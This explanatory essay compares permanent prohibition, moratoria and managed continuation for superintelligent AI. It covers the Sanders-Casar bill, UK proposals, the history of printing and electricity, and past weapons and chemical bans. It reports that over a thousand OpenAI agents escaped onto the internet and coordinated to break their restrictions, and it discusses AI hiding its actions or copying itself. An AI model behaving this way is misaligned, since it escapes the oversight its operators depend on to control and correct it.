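# Permanent Prohibition, Temporary Moratorium or Managed Continuation: How to Respond to a Dangerous Technology

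## What are the three responses, and how do they differ?

Governments can respond in three broad ways to a technology that could bring both large benefits and severe harm. A *permanent prohibition* is a ban with no end date and no stated condition for lifting it. A *moratorium*, or pause, is a halt intended to end on a set date or once a stated condition is met. *Managed continuation* lets development proceed under rules, tests, limits on pace or defensive measures meant to reduce the danger. In civil aviation, for example, airlines may carry passengers only in aircraft whose design a regulator has certified.

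A *conditional prohibition* sits between a ban and a pause. It has no end date, but it lifts if a set condition, such as proof of safety, is ever met. It can look just like a moratorium on paper. The main difference is that people who declare a moratorium expect it to end, while those who impose a conditional prohibition leave open whether it will. In both cases, the date, event or finding that ends the halt is its *exit condition*.

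Campaigners and politicians use these words loosely. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the British government about its plans for an "international moratorium" on superintelligent AI. He thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). By September the same group had drafted a bill to prohibit the technology. Five choices define a proposal more reliably than its label does: what it stops, for how long, what ends the halt, where it applies, and who decides.

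A halt can stop research, development, deployment or use. A ban on use alone still lets laboratories build the technology. Banning research restricts even people who have built nothing. Some proposals instead restrict an input, such as the data centers that house the computers AI runs on. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop new construction until Congress enacts legislation to protect the public from AI. Nobody can tell in advance how long that halt would last, but the passage of a law is a public event and a more definite end point than a condition such as "when the technology is safe."

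A halt in one country is easier to enact than a worldwide one, but it leaves competitors abroad free to continue. The decision to halt can rest with a legislature, a regulator, an international body or the developers themselves. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites commitments three AI companies have already made to halt their own work. Meta promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. These commitments are a form of moratorium, but each company decides when its own halt should begin and end.

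### The terms of the AI debate

Artificial intelligence, in the broad definition of the House of Lords Library, is the ability of computer systems to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Superintelligence* means AI that substantially exceeds human ability at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. (President Trump muddied the word in September 2026, when he announced that he would call all AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake.)

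Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, put the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at roughly 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). More compute has reliably brought more ability, as Aguirre (2024) points out in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, and an official can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Compute therefore appeals to lawmakers as a stand-in for danger, though a rough one, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute and developers who start from an existing model need far less of it.

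Aguirre's list of dangers starts with job losses that come too fast for society to adjust. It also includes mass surveillance, the concentration of power in a few unaccountable companies, and help for terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons. The most extreme dangers are the permanent disempowerment of humanity and human extinction, which could follow if people lost control of machines more capable than themselves. The potential benefits include medical and scientific advances, higher productivity and, in the words of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, "solutions to major global challenges". Few people on any side deny that AI could bring such benefits, but people disagree about whether superintelligence is needed to get them. Aguirre thinks weaker systems could provide nearly all the benefits people really want, in which case a permanent ban would give up little. If he is wrong,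 a ban could give up a great deal.

### A bill that uses all three

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The sponsors cited an incident revealed in July, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the restrictions on them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

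The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause "advanced AI" temporarily, and put advanced AI under supervision after the pause. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system would count as superintelligence if it either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, including any that someone could easily modify to do so. The word "match", since dropped, would have extended the ban to a machine only as good as a person.

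Advanced AI, for the purposes of the pause, means systems whose training took 10^25 operations or more. By Aguirre's figure that is about the size of GPT-4, so the pause would cover new models no larger than the leading one of 2023. Casar has stressed that other AI work could go on. Once the pause ended, companies would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. They would also have to submit plans before development and win final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). On the five choices, the three parts of the bill come out like this:

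| | Superintelligence | Advanced AI, at first | Advanced AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Development and deployment | Development | Only work without a charter or approval |
| For how long | Permanently | From the start until the exit condition holds | No halt |
| What ends the halt | Only a new act of Congress | A fully staffed department with clear rules | Not applicable |
| Where | United States, with a duty to seek agreements abroad | United States | United States |
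| Who decides | Congress | The new department, by finishing its rules | The new department, case by case |

The pause ends when a government department reaches a required state, which officials can bring about by doing their jobs. This condition does not require any discovery about how to control AI. The pause would therefore continue if the department were slow, however safe the technology had become, and it could end before the hard scientific questions were answered.

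Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law and is unlikely to in its present form. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), it had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. That Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its unfinished bills lapse with it. In November Casar was already discussing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning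 AI that designs and builds better AI.

Critics of the bill have concentrated on its breadth. Besides superintelligence, it would outlaw any system that shows one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, compares this list with the sponsors' press release, in which they wrote that today's models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. On the sponsors' own description, then, the bill would ban frontier models now in use. It would also punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

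On the wording, this objection looks sound, and it exposes a problem with the bill's design. A chatbot that millions of people use for harmless work could count as advanced AI because of its training compute, and so be eligible for a charter one day, while a single listed trait put it under a ban with no exit. The bill promises a future of supervised AI, but the ban might leave few models to supervise. The sponsors could answer that models able to hack and to speed up the development of their successors are the ones that worry them, and their summary does task the department with overseeing the removal of dangerous capabilities. But then "superintelligence ban" is a misleading name, since part of the measure covers systems well short of superintelligence.

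Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected to the ban's permanence as well as its breadth. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, might be necessary, but called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He preferred Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build more powerful systems "only if and when" they could demonstrate adequate control to a capable independent authority. Unlike the Sanders-Casar ban, this conditional prohibition would give companies a standard to aim at and a reason to pay for safety research. It would also give a great deal of power to whoever sat on the authority.

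In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to propose a parallel bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on September 8, 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* gives its purpose as the "effective prevention" of the development of superintelligence within the United Kingdom, and the group describes a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement. The idea has some establishment support. A former Defence Secretary, writing for the British defense think tank RUSI, has compared the threat from superintelligence to that of nuclear war. But Sobel's is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

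Sobel has also worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a different British bill, which would let ministers order data centers to shut down in an emergency. The amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. It does not require the system to be cleverer than people. A definition based on danger directly addresses what worries legislators, but a developer may be unable to tell whether a system meets it until something has gone wrong. Definitions based on ability are easier to test in advance, but they also cover harmless systems.

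### Two hard cases

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories include Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full statement, which is one sentence long. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably and strong public buy-in.

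The proposal's backers describe it in different ways. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but simply a demand for adequate safety measures. Under the definitions used here, it is a conditional prohibition. It has no end date and sets two conditions, with no prediction of whether they will ever be met. Even if they were, the words "not before" would not require anyone to lift the ban, and the proposal doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree or the public has bought in.

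Russell has a point, since the rule that lets certified aircraft fly also bans uncertified ones, and nobody calls it a moratorium on aviation. But aircraft makers know how to pass their test, whereas the institute supports the statement on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. A test that nobody can pass has the effect of a ban. Russell's description also leaves out half of the exit condition, public buy-in, which is not a safety measure. Engineers could satisfy every safety inspector and the public might still not want a superintelligence built.

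The poll that the institute published with the statement fits the conditional reading, since 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That figure doesn't show how many would want it even then. Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" appears to be based on the finding that 5 percent favored the current, unregulated course, which is weaker support than the claim suggests.

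Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are harder to classify. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a treaty of unlimited duration to prevent this, and Aaron Scher and colleagues at the same institute have drafted one. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once it knows how, so their aim is a moratorium, however long. A treaty with no end date and no stated condition for lifting it would still be a permanent prohibition in form, and that form would bind governments long after the treaty's first advocates had gone.

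People can also support a permanent law for a time-limited reason. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backed the Sanders-Casar bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

Fewer people want superintelligence never to be built than the word "ban" suggests. Sanders explicitly asks for a permanent ban. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called building such machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". The actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also consider superintelligence unnecessary, which falls just short of saying it should never be built. Moore, Fry and Harari all signed the conditional statement. Aguirre's phrase in 2024 was "Not now, perhaps not ever." Bengio speaks of what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he clearly has its eventual arrival in mind.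 Supporters of managed continuation include AI companies that have proposed ways to slow development without stopping it. Trump argued for going faster when he told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

For the next few years, people who want a halt until superintelligence is safe and people who want it never built can support the same law. But a ten-year halt can target the chips and training methods that exist today, while a permanent ban must also cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

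## What do printing and electricity show about stopping a transformative technology?

People who oppose a halt to AI often cite the printing press and electric power. Contemporaries warned of grave harm from each, and some asked the authorities to forbid it. Both went ahead, and few people today would give up either. The two histories favor managed continuation over permanent prohibition, but they are more complicated than this summary, and they are weaker evidence about a technology whose worst failure might leave no chance to recover.

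### Printing in Europe

Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, and the first press reached Venice in 1469. Within five years Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, asked Venice's head of state, Doge Nicolò Marcello, to "lay low the printing-presses". History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* gives his plea in full. He complained that printers sold books so cheaply that "a true writer dies of hunger", that they put the love poetry of Ovid and Tibullus into the hands of the young, and that they let half-educated people pass themselves off as teachers. Filippo had a stake in the matter, since he sent the plea with a book he had written out by hand and hinted that he would welcome a reward.

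The Doge ignored him. By 1500 almost 150 Venetian presses had published more than 4,000 editions, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*. The republic left the trade almost uncontrolled until 1515, when it appointed Andrea Navagero as official reviser of books. Even then the main concern was producing correct editions that would sell, according to the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright.

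Other rulers were stricter, but they mostly targeted particular texts and printers. The Catholic Church restricted Protestant and other "heretical" works but not the press itself. King Francis I of France came closest to abolishing it. In January 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, he banned all printing in his kingdom. He dropped the ban within weeks and turned to a plan for a small number of approved printers.

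England controlled printing for much longer. The crown chartered the Stationers' Company, a London guild, in 1557 and relied on it to police the trade. The Licensing Act of 1662 required official approval before publication and limited the number of master printers. Parliament let the act lapse in 1695. Its critics, including the philosopher John Locke, objected to the guild's monopoly and to the expense and delay of licensing at least as much as to censorship. Printing had continued throughout, and the government still controlled it after 1695, but by prosecuting authors and printers for libel or sedition after publication instead of requiring approval beforehand.

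### What an early press was worth

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, provides the best available estimate of what Venice would have lost if it had listened to Filippo. Printers set up in about 205 European cities between 1450 and 1500, and Dittmar compared the later population growth of these cities with that of cities without presses. He used population growth as a sign of prosperity because people in this period moved to places with good wages and prospects. Between 1500 and 1600, the printing cities grew about 20 percentage points more. The gap stayed much the same after he allowed for size, universities, ports, political status and other influences on growth. The same cities had shown no significant growth advantage in the century before 1500.

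Printers may still have chosen cities that were likely to grow anyway. Dittmar therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by affecting who gets the technology. The method for casting type was a trade secret, and most of the early printers had learned it from Gutenberg's circle. They spread outward from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Using this approach, Dittmar attributed 78 percentage points of growth to printing.

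That larger number deserves little weight because its margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be close to zero. *Rethinking “Distance From”* (Zhao, 2023) also challenges the method. Neighboring cities resemble one another in many ways, so distance from almost any point on the map can appear to explain who adopted a technology. Zhao's simulations often produced such false results even when the technology had not spread from that point. Dittmar had checked for this by replacing Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found that distance from any of the five had no significant effect on growth. His check helps, but it doesn't answer Zhao's historical objection that distance was a poor guide to who had access to the technology.

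The 20-point gap doesn't depend on the instrument. It suggests that cities without a press lost growth, even though their residents could buy books from elsewhere. Books were hard to transport because they were heavy and easily damaged by damp, and much of the benefit came from having printers, scholars and merchants in the same streets. Presses printed arithmetic textbooks and bookkeeping manuals for merchants, and the gains were concentrated in ports. Some of the growth may also have come from people moving from cities without presses, in which case Europe as a whole gained less than the printing cities did. Dittmar assumed that this effect was small. Economists looking at whole countries have found little sign that printing raised productivity.

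For the choice between a ban and going ahead, the estimate is most useful as a measure of what a single city loses by forgoing printing while its neighbors adopt it. If all of Europe had halted printing, no city would have fallen behind a rival, but everyone would have gone without printed books.

### The Ottoman case

The Ottoman state did not officially sanction a press for Ottoman Turkish, which was then written in Arabic script, until the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in 1485, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, the ban held, and the empire fell behind Europe as a result. Any such ban cannot have covered all printing, because Jewish printers produced a Hebrew book in Istanbul in 1493.

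Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, argue that the delay served the sultans' interests. Religious scholars helped a sultan collect taxes by persuading the public that his rule was legitimate. Mass printing would have weakened the scholars' hold on learning, and with it their usefulness to him. The authors express this as a simple model in which the ruler's revenue is

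R(θ) = β₀S₀ · θe^(γθ)

Here S₀ is what the economy produces above its needs, and the constant β₀ scales the ruler's share. θ measures how productively people may use the new technology, from 1 (no use) to a maximum of θ*. γ measures the technology's effect on legitimacy and is negative if the technology undermines it. More productive use enlarges the economy, but when γ is negative it also shrinks the ruler's share, and revenue stops rising when θ reaches −1/γ.

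Suppose a technology could double the surplus, so that θ* is 2. If γ is above −0.5, the ruler's revenue keeps rising up to full use of the technology, so he permits everything. If γ is between −1 and −0.5, he permits some uses and forbids the rest. If γ is below −1, he suppresses the technology entirely, even though it would have made his subjects richer. The model also accounts for the sultans' eagerness to acquire firearms, which increased both their revenue and the army's ability to support them. European rulers had less to fear from the press because they already had sources of legitimacy besides the Church.

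The ban that this explanation accounts for may never have existed. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, Schwartz (2017) traced the story of the two sultans as a rumor that early modern Europeans started, nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted, and twentieth-century historians put into settled form. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she concludes that the surviving sources "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing". She also objects to asking why the Ottomans failed to print, because asking this means assuming that print was bound to revolutionize their society as it had Europe's.

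An early European report shows how the rumor might have grown. The Habsburg ambassador Ogier de Busbecq wrote in the sixteenth century that the Turks could not "be induced as yet to use printing", because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed (quoted in Pearse 2009, *Printing banned by Islam?*). He describes a reluctance to print but mentions no law against it.

The later record also casts some doubt on the idea that religious scholars held printing back. İbrahim Müteferrika founded the first official Turkish-language press in 1727 with a ruling from the empire's chief religious authority. The ruling excluded books on Islamic law, theology, scriptural commentary and the sayings of the Prophet, and assigned religious scholars to check the accuracy of the rest. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*,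 found that scholars and calligraphers went on to edit books, run presses and design type. The partial permission fits the model's middle case fairly well, but the scholars' cooperation fits it less well, although their predecessors could have opposed printing.

In his decree permitting printing, the sultan expected books to "become numerous". Yet according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the following century. This delay is perhaps the strongest evidence that a ban was not the main obstacle, since lifting one should have led to many more books. Weak demand and a flourishing manuscript trade probably mattered more. The Ottoman case is therefore weak evidence of the harm a permanent prohibition does, because there is little evidence for the decrees banning printing and the delay had other causes.

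### Electricity in New York

High-voltage electricity killed people in public, which gave its opponents a much stronger case than Filippo had. From 1880 companies lit New York's streets with arc lamps that ran on thousands of volts, and strung the lines on poles already crowded with telegraph and telephone wires. In 1882 Thomas Edison opened a rival system that delivered direct current, which flows one way, through buried cables at about 110 volts. It could serve only customers within a mile or so of the generator. In 1886 George Westinghouse began selling alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers could raise its voltage to carry it cheaply over long distances, then lower it for the customer.

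An 1884 state law had ordered the companies to bury their wires, but they had mostly put it off. In April 1888 a dangling wire killed a boy who touched it, and other deaths followed. On October 11, 1889, John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, climbed into a tangle of wires near City Hall to work on telegraph lines, which should have carried only a weak current. One of them was touching a high-voltage line some distance away. The current killed Feeks, and his burning body hung above a lunchtime crowd while other workers struggled to get it down.

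Mayor Hugh Grant ordered unsafe lines removed. The companies won a court injunction, but it was lifted in December, and city crews cut down poles and wires, leaving much of New York without street lighting. This was a limited moratorium. It stopped one dangerous use in one city, and the companies could restore service once their lines were safe.

Edison wanted to go much further. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, published in the *North American Review* in November 1889, he wrote, "My personal desire would be to prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents." He argued that burying the wires would only move the deaths to manholes, houses and offices, and he called for legal limits on voltage. Harold Brown, an electrical engineer who had secret help from Edison's side, had already proposed a limit of 300 volts for alternating current. That limit would have kept the technology legal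 but removed its main advantage, which was sending power long distances cheaply. In early 1890 Edison supported a bill to limit voltage in Virginia, but it failed, and alternating current later became the standard.

Edison, who sold the low-voltage alternative, was right that high-voltage wires were killing people but wrong about the remedy. New York buried its wires, and manufacturers improved their insulation. Insurers, who had to pay for electrical fires, sent an engineer named William Merrill to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The next year he set up the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which examined electrical products for hazards before they went into buildings. Engineers, insurers and other groups combined the several conflicting sets of wiring rules used in the United States into the National Electrical Code of 1897, which cities and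 states wrote into law.

Eight years passed between Feeks's death and the code. The correction worked because failures were easy to see, and investigators could trace them to a particular wire and owner. A bad installation in New York did not endanger Chicago, and dangerous wires could be switched off. Electricity still kills people every year, but not in a way that threatens society.

### The argument from past false alarms

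Opponents of a halt to AI draw a general lesson from histories like these. Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. People predicted terrible harm from printing, electricity and other transformative technologies.
2. They were wrong, and stopping those technologies would have cost far more than the harms did.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
4. So predictions of terrible harm from AI are probably wrong too, and a halt would be a mistake.

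Versions of this argument are common in Washington. Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* quotes Elon Musk's remark that AI is "summoning the demon" alongside a sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon, who supposedly told his flock to "root out printing or printing will root us out". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Don’t Panic* (2026) predicts that the economy will adapt to AI as it adapted to earlier inventions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a recurring pattern of wonder, then fear, then laws that protect established firms and suppress experimentation.

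Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* claims instead that opponents of new technology rarely win. Filippo lost, and so did the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. But losing doesn't show that a movement was wrong. The article notes that in the decades before the 1840s, British productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not. A skilled worker who lost a trade in 1812 might not have lived to see the gains.

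Filippo's complaints were partly right, though the second premise treats every old alarm as the same mistake. Scribes remained in demand for decades after the first presses, so his fear for their trade was at least premature. His complaint about quality had more substance. An error-ridden edition of Ovid from Bologna became the standard text because it came out a few months before a far better one from Rome. He also feared that ordinary people would interpret the Bible for themselves and leave the Church. Enormous numbers did, and historians doubt that the Reformation could have spread as it did without the press.

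Protestants would not call that a harm, but the wars that followed are harder to excuse. During the Thirty Years War (1618 to 1648), parts of northeastern Germany lost as much as 30 percent of their people, and the output of German presses fell by roughly 80 percent. Dittmar suggests that religious conflict may have cancelled the economic gains from printing in Germany and the Netherlands. The prediction that cheap books would bring religious upheaval was correct, though printing was not the only cause of the war, and few would conclude that Venice should have banned the press.

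The list of technologies is also biased. People who look back at transformative technologies tend to choose ones that spread and did well. They tend to leave out the weapons and biotechnologies that governments restricted in response to alarm, and nobody knows what would have happened without those restrictions. They also leave out alarms that proved right. Public health scientists warned against putting lead in gasoline in the 1920s, but the United States didn't finish removing it from fuel for ordinary road vehicles until 1996.

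The bias is total for disasters that kill everyone. Nobody would be left to list them, so the list would contain no such case however large the danger had been. People can still learn something from the record about lesser disasters, which leave survivors to write them down.

Even a long and unbiased record of false alarms would leave some risk. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a standard rule for estimating a probability from a short record. If 20 comparable alarms had all proved false, the rule would put the chance that the next one is true at (0 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 4.5 percent. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would take nearly a thousand false alarms in a row. The rule is crude, and it assumes that the cases are alike. A 4.5 percent chance might justify carrying on if the alarm were about the job market, but not if it were about human extinction.

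The argument depends mostly on its third premise. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from a technology think tank, concedes that if AI really were a technology like no other, the good record of the past two hundred years would be "much less reassuring", but it denies that AI is so different. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian legislators the opposite. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said a general-purpose AI would be different in kind because it "could automate the process of automation". People still had to invent the next machine after the power loom replaced one kind of work, whereas an AI of the sort Bourgon describes could take over the inventing too.

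AI failures can also be harder to notice than electrical ones. Feeks died in front of a crowd, and the city knew the cause at once, whereas OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had escaped. Engineers might not get the chance to trace the fault and rewrite the rules if a system can hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere.

Optimists have a stronger case when they admit that many of the harms were real but point out that people were bad at choosing remedies in advance. Edison understood electricity as well as anyone alive and still concluded that only a ban or a low voltage limit would work. People learned the methods that did work from experience with wires, fires and insurance claims. A halt would have kept them from gaining that experience. It would also have protected Edison's business, much as English licensing protected the Stationers' Company. Those who want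 to halt AI cannot assume that their own rules would be free of such interests. Brookings similarly argues that governments should regulate a technology's effects rather than act on broad fears of the technology itself.

Optimists can add that people have also called earlier technologies unique. People in the fifteenth century thought printing was unlike anything before it, and in important ways they were right, but societies still adapted to it.

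This reply is persuasive for harms that resemble the old ones, such as lost jobs, bad information and defective products. People can see these harms, measure them and change the rules, and halting too early could do more harm than it prevents. But the reply holds only if people can survive the first serious failure and learn from it. Those who most want to stop superintelligence believe that its first serious failure could leave no one able to correct it. The history of printing and electric wiring doesn't show that they are wrong. They still have to show that such a failure is likely enough to justify a halt, and Filippo's example is a good reason not to accept that claim without evidence.

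## When has a technology been prohibited for good, and did the ban hold?

Governments have had more success banning weapons and industrial chemicals than Filippo had with the printing press. All five permanent bans in this table remain in force. States or companies have broken three of them, but nobody is known to have broken the laser and cloning bans.

| Ban | What it forbids | Value of the technology | Substitutes | How others could see cheating | Result |
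|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or keeping germ weapons | Doubtful in battle, though Soviet leaders rated it highly | Nuclear and conventional weapons | No inspections, only spies, defectors and accidents | Secret Soviet program for about 20 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Low against troops with masks, high against civilians | Conventional weapons | Inspections of declared sites and chemical plants | Destruction of all declared stocks, but repeated attacks in Syria |
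| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Modest | Ordinary weapons and lasers that dazzle | No inspections, but distinctive injuries | No confirmed use |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Making and using ozone-destroying chemicals, in stages | Large commercial value | Other coolants and propellants | Air sampling around the world | About 99 percent phased out |
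| National laws on human cloning, from the 1990s | Creating a baby by cloning | Small | Other fertility treatment | Genetic tests on the child | No confirmed birth |

### Weapons, with and without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons program in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. His advisers considered such weapons unreliable in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It lost little by giving up germ weapons, and a treaty might stop poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing.

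The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly enlarged its biological weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the program was inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization.

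In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the real cause but could not prove it. Proof came only in the 1990s, when American and Russian scientists mapped the victims' locations and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had defected to Britain, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the program existed.

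The lack of inspections also led to suspicion of states that were complying with the treaty. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans still had their own program until he toured their former sites in 1991. Governments spent years drafting inspection rules, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss violators while exposing commercial and defense secrets.

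Since 1997, inspectors have overseen the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, including the last of the United States' stockpile in July 2023. But inspectors mostly check what governments declare. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes. Its forces kept using chemical weapons, including chlorine, which has too many ordinary uses for any treaty to abolish it. International investigators concluded that a Syrian helicopter dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. That year, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy, less than six months after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's entire declared stockpile. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

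Inspections therefore made a large difference. They allowed rivals to disarm together and made violations easier to prove, but Syria kept violating the ban even after proof emerged.

Blinding lasers were easier to ban. Governments agreed to do so in 1995, before any army had come to depend on them. The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers for aiming, dazzling and disabling sensors, even if someone is blinded by accident. This narrow wording made the ban easy to accept, because military planners could still get much of what they wanted legally.

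### Chemicals and clones

Refrigerators, spray cans and foam factories used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs is the best example of a permanent ban on a product with great commercial value.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs worked for several reasons. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining was in most countries' interest. Richer members paid for poorer ones to convert their factories and gave them more time to comply. Governments began with partial cuts and deepened them as substitutes improved, with exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers.

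Some producers broke this ban too. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The illegal production slightly delayed the recovery of the ozone layer but didn't prevent it, because the damage from CFCs builds up over decades, which leaves time to respond.

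The bans on human cloning are harder to interpret. Dolly the sheep, whose birth Scottish researchers announced in 1997, was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned cloning a human baby. Negotiations on a global treaty failed because governments disagreed about whether it should also ban cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The United States still has no federal statute against cloning a human baby.

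Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. A company linked to a UFO religion announced one in 2002 but offered no evidence. The laws may be only part of the reason, since cloning is dangerous for the child and few people want it. Technical difficulty is becoming a weaker explanation, because Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Scientists who tried to clone a person would lose their careers, and that threat may matter more than the lack of a treaty.

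### Technologies nobody built

Technologies have also been stopped without a formal ban. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, lists dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet.

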